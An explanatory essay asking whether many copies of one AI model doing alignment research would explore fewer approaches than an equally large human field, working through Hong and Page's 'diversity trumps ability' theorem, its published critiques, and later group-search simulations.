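# Cognitive diversity versus copies of one model as a research workforce

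## The two workforces and the argument about them

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Until recently, people did nearly all of this research. A leading plan for the coming years is to give a growing share of it to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a task, runs code and experiments, and writes up the results. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a chain in which many instances of the current model work with human researchers to figure out how to align the next model, which then joins the workforce studying its own successor.

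Such a workforce could be very large and consist entirely of copies of one model. A human field of the same size would contain people who trained in different places and disagree about what is worth trying. Would the copies explore fewer approaches than the people, and would that make the research worse?

### What copies share

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training fixes before the model is used. The weights determine a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. An instance, or copy, is one running session of this procedure. Thousands of instances can use the same weights at once, and ordinarily nothing an instance works out during its session changes them.

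Two copies that receive exactly the same text therefore compute the same probabilities, apart from rounding in the hardware. Their outputs can differ if their texts differ or if the random draw of tokens differs. The text includes the prompt, which holds the instructions, any memory (notes from earlier sessions), and any results returned by tools, so a copy that has just run an experiment has a result that the other copy lacks. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be drawn. One unlikely token early in a session can change everything after it, though only to text that the weights give some probability.

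Copies of one model share their weights, and Bowkis and colleagues add that they also share architecture, training data and the pressure of the training process. If developers train agents against one reward model (a model that scores answers during training), the agents inherit its biases. Two different models from the same company may have much of this in common too, so swapping one for the other probably adds less variety than you might expect from their different names.

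Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published measurements of its own research work in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were already doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

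Most of those agents were not doing safety research. In a sample week in July, safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the AI-driven part. If the agents were split in the same proportion as the AI-driven computing power, then roughly 3,600 of the 30,000 would have been doing safety work, though this is only a guess. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports Anthropic's caution that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety effort, since safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power.

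### The human field

The human workforce is small. By a count of staff at known organisations, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, at roughly 70 organisations, and another 500 or so on policy and governance. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Both figures are probably low. Such counts miss university researchers who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation, and they include few members of the post-training teams at AI companies, who shape a model's behaviour after its initial training. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* puts the number of people working on "iterative alignment", which is mostly what those teams do, at more than 500 "in some sense". The size of the field therefore depends a good deal on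 whether that work is counted as safety research.

The same review sorted public work from the year to the end of November 2025 into about 70 research agendas. Its *Methodology* page defines an agenda loosely, by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The page also estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. Effort is spread unevenly across the agendas. The review lists 57 outputs under miscellaneous red-teaming (attacking models to find their failures) and 44 under sparse coding (splitting a model's internal activity into separate features), but only six under debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. The companion website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, matches 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and six to corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown.

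Human researchers also have influences in common, including employers, funders and training programmes. The five largest employers in the staff count hold roughly three in ten of the technical jobs, and a fuller count of the big companies' teams would probably raise that share. Between 2019 and 2026, the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety. Of these, 120 credit the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in their acknowledgments, and ten credit the next most common philanthropic funder. Google DeepMind staff are authors on 107 of the papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Many newcomers enter the field through research fellowship programmes, which expect to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. One of them, MATS, led more of the conference papers than any other organisation.

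This describes only the core of the field, though. About three quarters of the papers show no tie to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, and that share has been rising. A fair comparison has to set copies against the whole field, which is more varied than the few organisations at its centre but still far from thousands of independent thinkers.

### What "equally large" could mean

Comparing two workforces of the same size requires a definition of size. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) provides convenient figures from a small trial of alignment research by copies of one model. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked a combined 800 hours, and the model use and training runs cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

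If the two teams are matched by headcount, the human team is nine people, each with a different education and different hunches. If they are matched by hours, the human team has twenty forty-hour weeks, which an employer could fill with one person or with twenty, so its variety depends on how many people the employer hires. If they are matched by cost, the size of the human team depends on pay. At an illustrative rate of $150 an hour, $18,000 buys 120 hours, or three weeks of one person's time, with nothing left for experiments. One person can try several ideas but brings only one set of habits to them, and nine copies could easily try a wider range of ideas even if they were very alike.

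So the objection that copies of one model are too alike is strongest when the two workforces have the same number of workers and weakest when they have the same budget. Headcount is also hard to define for software, because an agent can work day and night and start other agents, and a developer can double the count by splitting each job between two sessions.

Both comparisons are useful. Comparing equal numbers of people and copies isolates the effect of sameness, while comparing equal budgets is closer to the decision a laboratory faces. No laboratory could hire 3,600 alignment researchers next year in place of 3,600 agents, since the human field may not contain that many. In practice the choice is often between more copies and no additional researchers, so a finding that 3,600 people would search more widely would not, by itself, be a reason to do without the copies.

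### Diversity, ability and entropy

The usual vocabulary for this debate comes from Scott Page, an economist and complexity researcher whose work with Lu Hong produced the claim that diversity can beat ability. In *Making the Difference*, Page (2007) distinguishes two ways problem solvers can differ. A *perspective* is how a solver represents the set of possible answers, which determines which answers are next to each other. A *heuristic* is the solver's rule for moving from the current answer to a better one. Page's example is a cook with a bland soup who reaches for the cumin, notices the curry powder beside it and uses that instead. If the rack had been arranged by colour, the jar beside the cumin might have been cinnamon.

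Cognitive diversity is difference in perspectives and heuristics. Page distinguishes it from demographic diversity but expects the two to go together often, because people get their ways of seeing a problem from training, practice and experience. Copies of one model share their training, so cognitive diversity looks hard to get from them. Difference alone is also of little use. Page notes that an engineer who sorts car parts by weight will probably find ways to save fuel, while one who sorts them by colour probably won't.

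Ability is how well a solver does alone, averaged over a stated set of problems or starting points. The set needs to be stated because solvers can rank differently on different sets. A model might outperform every member of a human team at writing and running experiments but be worse than most of them at choosing which experiment to run.

Neither definition tells anyone how widely a group has actually searched. For that, researchers borrow a measure from information theory. Sort the group's ideas into categories and let *p*ᵢ be the share that falls in category *i*. The idea entropy, in bits, is

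H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

and it rises as the ideas spread more evenly over more categories. Take nine researchers who pursue nine different methods. Each share is 1/9, and H = log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Now let six of them pursue one method and three another. The shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and H comes to 0.39 + 0.53 = 0.92 bits. Raising 2 to the power H turns the result back into a number of methods: 9 in the first case and about 1.9 in the second. A group of nine people in which everyone is busy can be exploring fewer than two methods' worth of ground.

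Entropy can't be interpreted without knowing the categories, as two samples of human alignment research show. A language model sorted the 2,328 conference papers into seventeen subfields, giving an entropy of 3.0 bits, equivalent to eight equally used subfields. The roughly 770 outputs in the Arb Research review, divided among its seventy-odd agendas, give 5.8 bits, or about 56 equally used agendas. Part of the gap arises because Arb's reviewers set out to cover the field and the conferences did not, but much of it comes from Arb's finer categories. Comparing a figure for copies with one for humans means little unless the same person or program sorted both sets of ideas into the same categories.

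Group size also matters. Nine workers with one idea each cannot exceed 3.17 bits, however original they are, while 30,000 could in principle approach 15 bits.

Entropy also measures output rather than cognitive diversity. A manager who gives nine identical copies nine different instructions raises the entropy of their ideas without changing how any of them would search if left alone. Conversely, nine people who think quite differently may all choose the same method because it is plainly the best.

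### The argument

With these terms the case against a workforce of copies comes down to three premises.

1. On open problems, a group's success depends on the spread of its approaches as well as on the ability of its members.
2. Copies of one model spread less than the same number of human researchers.
3. Numbers, ability or deliberate assignment do not make up the loss.

If all three hold, copies will make less progress on open alignment problems than an equally large human group of similar ability, and perhaps less than a somewhat weaker group.

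Page gives two reasons to believe the first premise. When nobody knows which approach will work, a group that tries many is less likely to miss the good one. Solvers can also combine what they find, which Page thinks may be the larger benefit. Two different improvements to an assembly line give three options, because both can be made together, and three improvements give seven. Two solvers with the same heuristic find the same improvement, so they have only one option. Page acknowledges that the premise is least plausible when a problem is easy enough for one good solver to finish alone. Alignment has at least some problems that are harder than that, but it is far from clear how much of the daily work they make up.

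The second premise is a comparison, and people who find it obvious may be considering only one side. Human researchers herd around the same ideas. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves, without evidence to support it. A language model has learned from the writing of a vast number of people, and a single copy may be able to describe every one of Arb's agendas, which few human researchers could do. But the comparison depends on which ideas the copies choose to pursue when given an open problem, and that has to be measured because identical weights don't settle it.

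Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Anthropic, writing about its nine copies, suggests that the volume of their ideas might compensate for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. Volume could also make up for sameness if each copy has a large enough chance of proposing the idea a problem needs. If that chance is *p* and *n* copies draw independently, the chance that at least one proposes the idea is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, 3,000 copies find the idea about 95% of the time. With *p* at one in ten million, they find it about 0.03% of the time, and ten times as many copies would find it only about 0.3% of the time. An observer may be unable to tell these two cases apart for a long time. Someone must also recognise the idea when it turns up among thousands of others.

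Greater ability could also help by carrying a narrow search further than weaker researchers would take a broad one. Another way to reduce the sameness is to assign the copies different directions, as Anthropic did at the start of its work with nine copies. But someone has to choose the directions. Bowkis and colleagues class judging whether a body of research is broad enough among the tasks that are hard to supervise, because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. If a person chooses the directions, the breadth of the copies' work depends on that person's view of the field, and if a copy chooses them, they may be too similar to one another.

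A separate worry is that copies make the same mistakes. This affects how far anyone can trust the results, whereas the three premises concern how many approaches are tried, and either problem can occur without the other. Copies assigned to fifty different directions might all rely on one false assumption about how models behave, and fifty agreeing papers would then be much weaker evidence than they appear. Copies that all used the same method might still report its results correctly.

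## The theorem that diversity beats ability, and what it proves

The idea that a group's variety can matter more than its members' ability owes much of its standing to a theorem that Hong and Page (2004) proved in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagined an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants for a hard problem and can hire either the twenty with the highest scores or twenty at random. They took the theorem, now usually called "diversity trumps ability", to give conditions under which the random twenty do better. It bears directly on copies of one model because, in the proof, the team of top scorers turns out to consist of copies of one solver.

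### The assumptions

Hong and Page's model has a finite set X of possible answers and a function V that gives each answer a value between 0 and 1. Exactly one answer, x\*, has the value 1. A solver starts at some answer, searches in its own way and stops when it can find nothing better. The model represents this search by a function φ, where φ(x) is the answer the solver reaches from x. Two solvers that think differently but always reach the same answer from the same starting point therefore count as the same solver.

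Starting points come from a probability distribution ν that gives every answer some chance. A solver's ability is its average result,

E(V; φ, ν) = Σ V(φ(x)) ν(x)

where the sum runs over every x in X. Write Φ for the set of distinct solvers. The theorem needs five assumptions about them.

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every x | A solver never ends on a worse answer than it started from |
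| Stopping | φ(φ(x)) = φ(x) for every x | A solver that starts where it once stopped stays there |
| Difficulty | For every φ in Φ there is an x with φ(x) ≠ x\* | No solver finds the best answer from every start |
| Diversity | For every x ≠ x\* there is a φ in Φ with φ(x) ≠ x | At any answer short of the best, some solver moves |
| Uniqueness | Exactly one φ in Φ has the highest E(V; φ, ν) | One solver is abler than all the others |

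A group can get stuck only at an answer where every member stops. In the simplest arrangement, one member searches until it stops, and the next continues from that answer. Hong and Page form groups by drawing solvers from Φ at random. Every solver has a nonzero chance of being picked on each draw, and the same solver can be picked more than once.

The theorem is that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N > N₁, such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers do better together than the best N₁ from a separately drawn pool of N.

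### Four answers and three solvers

For example, suppose the answers a, b, c and d are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 (dividing by 4 would put them on the theorem's scale), and each is equally likely to be the starting point.

| Start | Value | A stops at | B stops at | C stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | d | b | a |
| b | 2 | d | b | c |
| c | 3 | c | d | c |
| d | 4 | d | d | d |
| Average result | | 3.75 | 3 | 2.75 |

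A is the strongest solver and fails only at c. A second copy of A fails there too, so two copies still average 3.75. When B and C work in relay from a, B goes to b and stops, C goes from b to c and stops, and B goes from c to d. They also reach d from every other start, so the two weaker solvers average 4 and beat any number of copies of A. A and B together also reach d from every start.

Difference alone doesn't guarantee a gain. If C works before A, it moves b to c, where A gets stuck, and the pair averages 3.5, less than A alone. Suppose each draw is equally likely to produce A, B or C, and members take turns in the order drawn. Random pairs then average about 3.64, less than two copies of A, but random trios average about 3.82, more than three copies. Hong and Page acknowledge that members of a small random group may still get stuck in the same places.

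### The proof

Let m be the chance of drawing the rarest solver in Φ. At any answer other than x\*, at least one solver moves, so a random draw produces a solver that stops there with probability at most 1 − m. The chance that all *n* members stop there is at most (1 − m)ⁿ. Adding this up over every answer except the best, Hong and Page find that the chance of the group having any shared sticking point is at most

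(|X| − 1)(1 − m)ⁿ

where |X| is the number of answers. This falls towards zero fast enough that, with probability one, a group that keeps growing eventually has no shared sticking point and always finds the best answer. In the example m is 1/3, so for ten members the bound is 3 × (2/3)¹⁰, or about 5%. The true chance is about 1.7%.

As the pool grows, the ablest solver's share of it approaches that solver's chance of being drawn, by the law of large numbers. A large enough pool therefore contains at least N₁ copies of the ablest solver, and the team of the top N₁ scorers consists entirely of those copies. In the example, a pool of sixty contains about twenty copies of A, and its best ten are almost certainly all copies of A. The stopping assumption implies that those ten do exactly as well as one A, and the difficulty assumption implies that one A sometimes fails, so the team sometimes fails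 too.

### Two mistakes

The assumptions as Hong and Page wrote them don't quite imply the theorem. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson gave a counterexample in which two answers have the same value. The answers a, b, c and d are worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. One solver goes from a to d but stops at b and at c. Another goes from a or b to c, and a third goes from a or c to b. Some solver moves from every answer except d, so the diversity assumption holds, but the only moves from b and c are to each other. A group that starts at either can move between them forever and never reach d, and no group does better than the first solver alone. Hong and Page had assumed that a solver who moves finds a better answer, which doesn't follow when values can tie.

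Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, dismissed Thompson's objections as "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity. Kuehn proposed a rule to break the tie between b and c, since a shopper who likes apples and oranges equally can still choose one. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, replied that with such a rule the group still wouldn't reach d. That's right if the rule only determines where the group stops. But if the rule changes V so that c counts as slightly better than b, the solver who goes from c back to b violates the progress assumption, so the counterexample fails.

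Page replied to Thompson in a 2015 letter that her example violated a condition in his book, which says that some solvers can find an answer of higher value. Romaniega compared the letter with the book and found that the condition printed there has the same gap, so Thompson did find an error. Either ruling out ties or requiring that some solver can strictly improve on every answer short of the best fixes the error, and neither change affects the argument about diversity.

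Romaniega found another mistake. Hong and Page wrote that if no two answers tie and all starting points are equally likely, there must be a single best solver. Suppose the answers a, b, c and d are worth 1, 2, 7/3 and 4. One solver stops at a and b but goes from c to d, while another goes from a and b to c and stops there. Both average 2.75. If they share the top rank, the team of top scorers can contain both, and together they always reach d, so no random group can beat them. A slight change in the value of c would break this tie, but Romaniega points out that practical measurements of ability give a range instead of an exact number, so several solvers could easily share the top rank. The theorem therefore has to assume uniqueness separately, and the best performers available for a team need not be alike.

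### Whether the theorem is trivial

Thompson's more damaging charge is that the repaired theorem has almost no content. Its assumptions directly imply that everyone working together always finds the best answer, that the most able solver alone sometimes doesn't, and that many copies of that solver do no better than one. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these three facts.

Romaniega makes the same point with a shorter proof. The best solver gets stuck somewhere, and the diversity assumption guarantees that another solver can make progress from there. Those two together therefore beat the best solver alone. The probability theory in the original proof only shows that repeated draws will produce suitable groups, and it would apply equally well to drawing coloured stones from a box.

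Kuehn's general complaint is that Thompson doesn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. The complaint has some merit, since every theorem follows from its assumptions, and a simple model can help show which assumptions a result depends on. But Page claimed more than that. In a passage Thompson quotes, Page's 2007 book *The Difference* says the claim that diversity beats ability is true "just as 1+1=2 is true". That certainty applies only to the step from the assumptions to the conclusion. The theorem gives no reason to believe that a real group contains people who can make progress where others in the group get stuck, because Hong and Page assume it.

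Romaniega contrasts this with Condorcet's jury theorem, in which the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right if its members vote independently and each is right more often than not. The theorem does not assume that conclusion, and proving it takes some mathematics.

Another complaint is that the contest is unfair. Romaniega shows that a large random group almost surely includes the ablest solver, so the theorem in effect compares everybody with one member of the same crowd. The four-answer example partly answers this, because B and C beat A without A's help. Romaniega accepts that such cases exist but calls the extra assumptions needed to guarantee them ad hoc. The cases still prove that two weaker solvers *can* beat any number of copies of a stronger one, though a theorem about existence can't show how often that happens.

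*What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, a later paper in political philosophy, takes a similar middle position: diversity doesn't really trump ability, but it can make "baton-passing" possible, and it is worth knowing when it does. That seems about right about the mathematics.

### What the theorem can't tell an employer

Hong and Page's theorem does not settle the hiring question they began with. Thompson illustrates this with a die whose six faces each stand for a different solver. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six solvers, while the best fifty from 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver. The first group outperforms the second, but no employer can hire fifty people from six applicants. To be fairly sure of drawing every one of 1,000 distinct applicants, an employer would need to draw thousands of times and duplicate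 anyone who came up more than once.

The theorem also doesn't cover a group size fixed in advance, such as twenty. As Romaniega explains, N₁ depends on the draws, and in effect the selector keeps drawing until the group is good enough. In Romaniega's example with twelve solvers, this takes about 17 draws on average if the group needs only the best solver and one who complements it, and about 36 if it needs all twelve. Hong and Page's computer simulation uses groups of ten and twenty, but Thompson shows that its solvers generally don't satisfy the theorem's diversity assumption, so the theorem doesn't explain the simulation's results.

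When the pool contains clones, choosing from more candidates can also produce a worse team, which Romaniega calls paradoxical. If a pool of twelve contains four each of A, B and C, its best ten are four As, four Bs and two Cs, and they always reach d. The best ten from a pool of sixty are all As, and they don't always reach d. Barring duplicates from teams removes both the paradox and the guarantee that the random group wins.

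These objections are strong when the theorem is used for hiring people, but weaker for software. A developer who has six models can run fifty instances drawn from the six, or fifty instances of the best one, so the clones that make the theorem absurd as hiring advice are ordinary in AI workforces. However, the theorem's assumption that copies of a solver achieve no more than one may not hold for AI models.

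### A theorem in the other direction

Romaniega also proves a theorem called "ability trumps diversity". In the ability group, no member ever makes an answer worse. From some answers, every member goes straight to the best answer, and from each of the others, exactly one member can improve on it. The diversity group has a wider range of moves, and from almost every answer its members can between them reach every better one, but one member makes one answer worse. Romaniega adds a rule for disagreements that ends the search wherever one member reverses another's step. Under this rule, the ability group always finds the best answer, while the diversity group sometimes fails.

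Romaniega does not claim that this result applies to society, and offers it to show how much the winner depends on the choice of assumptions. The result shows that well, but it is a much weaker argument for ability. The ability group still has somebody who can move on from every answer short of the best, which is the property that Hong and Page called diversity. The other group fails only because of the disagreement rule. If its members could keep taking turns, somebody would eventually move from the worse answer to the best one.

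### From identical solvers to copies of a model

If a deterministic solver A stops at c, then ten thousand copies of A starting at c will all stay there. This follows directly from the stopping assumption and doesn't require a theorem.

Deterministic copies can still help if they don't all work in a relay from one starting point. Suppose two copies of A start at independently chosen answers and the team keeps the better result. They fall short of d only when both start at c, which happens one time in sixteen, so their average rises from 3.75 to 3.94. Romaniega also suggests that a solver might improve its answer with more time and that copies might divide the work. Thompson gives the example of painting a house, where ten copies of one algorithm would all paint the same wall and ten people probably wouldn't. With language models, a manager can avoid this by telling each copy which wall to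 paint. A copy that reads notes on an earlier failure is also working from different text than the copy that failed.

Language models also usually sample at random, whereas Hong and Page's φ always leads from the same start to the same stopping point. The framework can accommodate this by treating the random draws for each session as fixed, which makes the session deterministic and gives it its own φ. A different set of draws gives a different φ. One model is therefore a population of solvers, and running *n* copies amounts to drawing *n* solvers at random from it. On this reading, the copies are a random group, which is the kind that wins in the theorem.

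Whether the copies win depends on how varied the population inside the model is. Let *q* be the chance that one copy gets past a particular answer. The chance that at least one copy does so is calculated in the same way as the chance that some copy proposes a rare idea. If A has a 5% chance of getting from c to d, 59 copies will succeed from c about 95% of the time, whereas one B would always succeed. A language model gives almost any text some probability, unless its software cuts off the least likely tokens, so *q* will seldom be exactly zero. Hong and Page's lemma would then imply that the copies also succeed eventually, but perhaps only after more attempts than anyone could pay for.

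Every solver in the theorem can recognise the good answer among these attempts, because Hong and Page give them all the same value function V and never let one finish on a worse answer than it started with. Romaniega notes that in many real problems nobody can observe V.

Copies have an advantage, though, when solvers pass work to one another. Hong and Page acknowledge that they leave out communication and learning, and that solvers with different perspectives may have trouble understanding one another's answers. They suggest that a firm might want people who see problems in a similar way but search for solutions differently. Copies of one model presumably share a way of seeing problems, so they should find it relatively easy to use one another's work. A mixed team would have to gain enough from its variety to make up for misunderstandings.

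That gain depends on where each kind of worker fails. The random draws differ from copy to copy, but *q* is the same, so if one copy is very unlikely to get past c, all the others are too. Suppose the chance at c is 0.1% for A and 50% for B. Twenty attempts by A succeed about 2% of the time, while ten by A and ten by B succeed about 99.9% of the time. If A had the higher chance at every answer, replacing any of its copies with B would lower the chance of progress. Human alignment researchers who are weaker than a model on average could still be worth adding if they have a better chance than the model on some problems. Hong and Page's diversity assumption presupposes that such problems exist, so finding out whether they do, and how common they are, requires evidence about actual researchers and models.

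## When ability wins in simulations of group search

Hong and Page's theorem compares a varied group with copies of one solver. The computer simulation in the same paper is a fairer comparison because its top performers are all different solvers. They still lose narrowly to a random group. Researchers who later changed the simulation's assumptions found many settings in which the top performers win.

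### Ten solvers on a ring

Hong and Page placed 2,000 possible answers in a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A solver's heuristic is an ordered list of three different step sizes, each from 1 to 12, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. A solver with the heuristic (1, 4, 11) checks the answer one place clockwise and moves there if it is better. It then does the same from its current position with the answer four places ahead, then eleven, then one again, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a better answer.

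Ability again means a solver's average result, here over all 2,000 starting points. Groups search in relay, taking turns until no member can improve on the answer.

In one run, the best solver averaged 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The ten best individually averaged 87.1, and ten solvers picked at random averaged 85.6. Working together, the ten best reached 93.2 and the random ten reached 94.7.

Hong and Page also measured how much the members of a group differed. For each pair, they took the share of the three positions in which the step sizes differ, and then averaged over all pairs. Over 50 runs the results were:

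| Setting | Best group: score | Random group: score | Best group: diversity | Random group: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| Twenty solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| Ten solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

Doubling the size of the groups halved the gap, because the best group became more varied as it grew. The gap widened when solvers were allowed longer steps, which raises the number of possible solvers to 6,840.

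The result held when Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of nine on 1,000 random landscapes in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Groups of the best performers averaged 92.53 and random groups averaged 94.82, with the random group scoring higher 97.6% of the time.

These margins are about two points in a hundred, but ten exact copies of the best solver in the run above would score only 87.3, about six points below the ten best solvers and more than seven below the random ten. Most of the benefit of a group in this simulation comes from having members who differ at all. Whether they are the best solvers or a random selection matters much less. Copies of a language model can vary through sampling, so they wouldn't fall this far behind, but they start from a weaker position than the "best" groups in these experiments.

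### Coverage, or randomness

The random group wins because it has more step sizes to try. On one landscape that Grim and colleagues describe, the nine best solvers used only five of the twelve step sizes, while nine solvers drawn at random have about eleven on average. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the simulation and found that nearly half of random groups of ten had all twelve. Such a group in effect checks every answer within reach, so a group of more able solvers can't do better.

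Checking everything can't be the whole explanation, though. When step sizes go up to 20, ten random solvers together have about sixteen of the twenty sizes on average and very rarely all of them, yet their lead is larger.

Thompson also reproduced the simulation's results but thought they showed the benefits of randomness. Computer scientists have known for decades that algorithms that make random choices can beat those that don't. Thompson built groups of ten with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, and every one scored below the median of 200 random groups. If diversity caused the success, the most diverse groups should have done best. Kuehn, otherwise a critic of Thompson, wrote in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* that this discussion of randomness had considerable value.

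Hong and Page's measure of diversity is the weak point, because it treats (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different although they contain the same step sizes. Ten solvers could reach the maximum score with only ten of the twenty step sizes, using (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on, through (9, 10, 1) and (10, 1, 2). A random group of ten would usually have more step sizes to try.

Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, replied to Thompson in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). According to Grim and colleagues, Singer argued that diverse groups are clearly stronger than random ones on some other measures of diversity. Their own tests support this, since groups they chose without any randomness to include as many different steps as possible did significantly better than random groups.

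Thompson was right that the published measure doesn't explain the result, but coverage explains it better than randomness does. Drawing at random is an easy way to get coverage when nobody knows which steps are useful. It works here because Hong and Page draw evenly from all possible heuristics. Sampling from a language model is much less even, so it may not produce much coverage.

### When ability carries over

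Neighbouring answers on Hong and Page's ring have unrelated values, so the "best" solvers on one landscape are not reliably good on others. On the landscape just mentioned, all nine of the best solvers had steps of 4 and 12. On the next two landscapes, none of the nine best had either. Across 100 landscapes, each step size appeared in between 20% and 30% of the top heuristics, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Grim and colleagues conclude that the top performers are better described as the luckiest. An expert at judging the fuel efficiency of this year's cars should also do well on next year's, but the original simulation includes no expertise that carries over in this way.

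A laboratory that runs thousands of copies of its strongest model chooses that model because it has done well on many tasks. Hong and Page's simulation leaves out this ability to do well across tasks, which matters most when comparing copies of one model with a diverse group.

Grim and colleagues put it back by smoothing the landscape. They assigned random values only to some points on the ring and joined these points with straight slopes. With a smoothing factor of 4, these points are about four places apart on average. For each factor from 0 to 20, they compared nine random solvers with the nine best on 100 landscapes.

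With steps of up to 12, random groups beat the best performers below a factor of 4 and lost to them above it. The best performers' lead was consistent but small. At a factor of 6, they scored 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the random groups scored 0.756.

The best solvers on smooth landscapes have recognisable skills. At a factor of 5, steps of 1 and 12 each appear in 99.5% of the top heuristics. A step of 1 lets a solver climb a slope to its peak, and a step of 12 gives it the best chance of jumping across a valley to another slope. A solver with both steps does well on nearly any smooth landscape.

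Grim and colleagues suggest that, with the other settings unchanged, diversity beats ability only where it is unclear that the top performers are experts. Their figures don't fit this neatly, because random groups still win at a factor of 1, where the top performers evidently have some real expertise. Nearly all the top heuristics there already include a step of 1, and success on one landscape predicts success on another much better than it does when values are fully random.

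Three other conditions shift the balance:

- **The range of methods.** At a smoothing factor of 8, experts win when steps go up to 12, and random groups win when steps go up to 24. As a rough rule, random groups win once the longest step is at least three times the smoothing factor.
- **The size of the group.** In tests with groups of three, six and nine, smaller groups favoured the best performers.
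- **How members work together.** In a tournament, all members search from the same answer at once, and everyone then starts again from the best result. Hong and Page thought this made no difference, but Grim and colleagues found that it strongly favours random groups when steps go beyond about 10.

Mixed groups often did better than groups made up only of experts or only of random members. In relay on the smoother landscapes, the strongest groups of nine had seven or eight experts and one or two random members. In tournaments, three or four experts were enough, and adding more made the group worse. When steps went up to 12, a single expert, which is equivalent to nine exact copies, scored far below all these groups. This result is useful for a laboratory because it can keep its best model and still add a few different workers.

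### A stairway to climb

Reijula and Kuorikoski introduced ability differently, by keeping the random values on the ring but adding a stairway. The stairway is a series of answers, spaced at particular distances from one another, whose values rise steadily. A solver with the right step sizes can climb it, while others get stuck among the random values.

On a stairway that needed three different steps, small groups of top performers beat small random groups. Their lead shrank as groups grew and was no longer significant above ten members, because the random groups again had nearly every step. When the stairway needed more kinds of step and the groups were large, random groups had a slight advantage. Each solver has room for only three steps, so only a group whose members have different steps can climb a stairway that needs five.

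Reijula and Kuorikoski also tested an older model that Hong and Page used to explain their ideas. An answer in this model is a string of yes-or-no decisions, and each heuristic reverses a particular set of them. When the values, starting points and order of heuristics were all random, neither the group of top performers nor the random group did systematically better. The group of top performers did clearly better when groups started from the same point as the individuals had in their ability test and used their heuristics in the same order.

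The proposed explanation is that a solver with three heuristics can reach at most eight strings from any start, out of more than a million when there are twenty decisions. This is only a partial explanation, because each new heuristic can double the number of strings within reach. But the test does show that Hong and Page's result depends on the design of the ring as well as on diverse search. Reijula and Kuorikoski still think diversity probably helps groups solve problems, but they argue that these models can't show when it helps more than ability does.

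### Two members and twenty skills

The mathematicians Geller and Misiurewicz, in *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, published in the January 2023 *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, set the landscape aside altogether. In the examples they plot there are twenty skills, and a problem is a set P of the skills that could help with it. The more skills P contains, the easier the problem. Each member has a strength between 0 and 1 in every skill, which is the chance of making progress with it if it is relevant. Write R₁(i) and R₂(i) for the two members' chances of failing with skill i. If all failures are independent, the team fails with probability

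∏ R₁(i) R₂(i)

where the product runs over every skill i in P. Averaging over all problems with the same number of relevant skills gives the team's chance at that level of difficulty.

Take one team whose members have the same two skills, each at a strength of 0.7. The members of another team are weaker, with two skills each at a strength of 0.5, but they have no skill in common. The formula gives these chances of success:

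| Skills that would help, out of 20 | Stronger members, same skills | Weaker members, different skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 41.1% | 42.5% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| 20 | 99.2% | 93.8% |

Teams chosen for diversity do better on harder problems, while teams chosen for ability do better on easier ones. If almost any skill would work, the team mainly needs someone who is good at something, but if only one or two skills would help, it needs someone who has one of them. Geller and Misiurewicz say they don't know how far this applies to real life, and different numbers in the simulation would move the crossover point or remove it.

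"Harder" here also means only that fewer approaches work. The model doesn't cover problems where everyone knows the right approach but carrying it out takes exceptional skill. Such skill would probably matter more on those problems.

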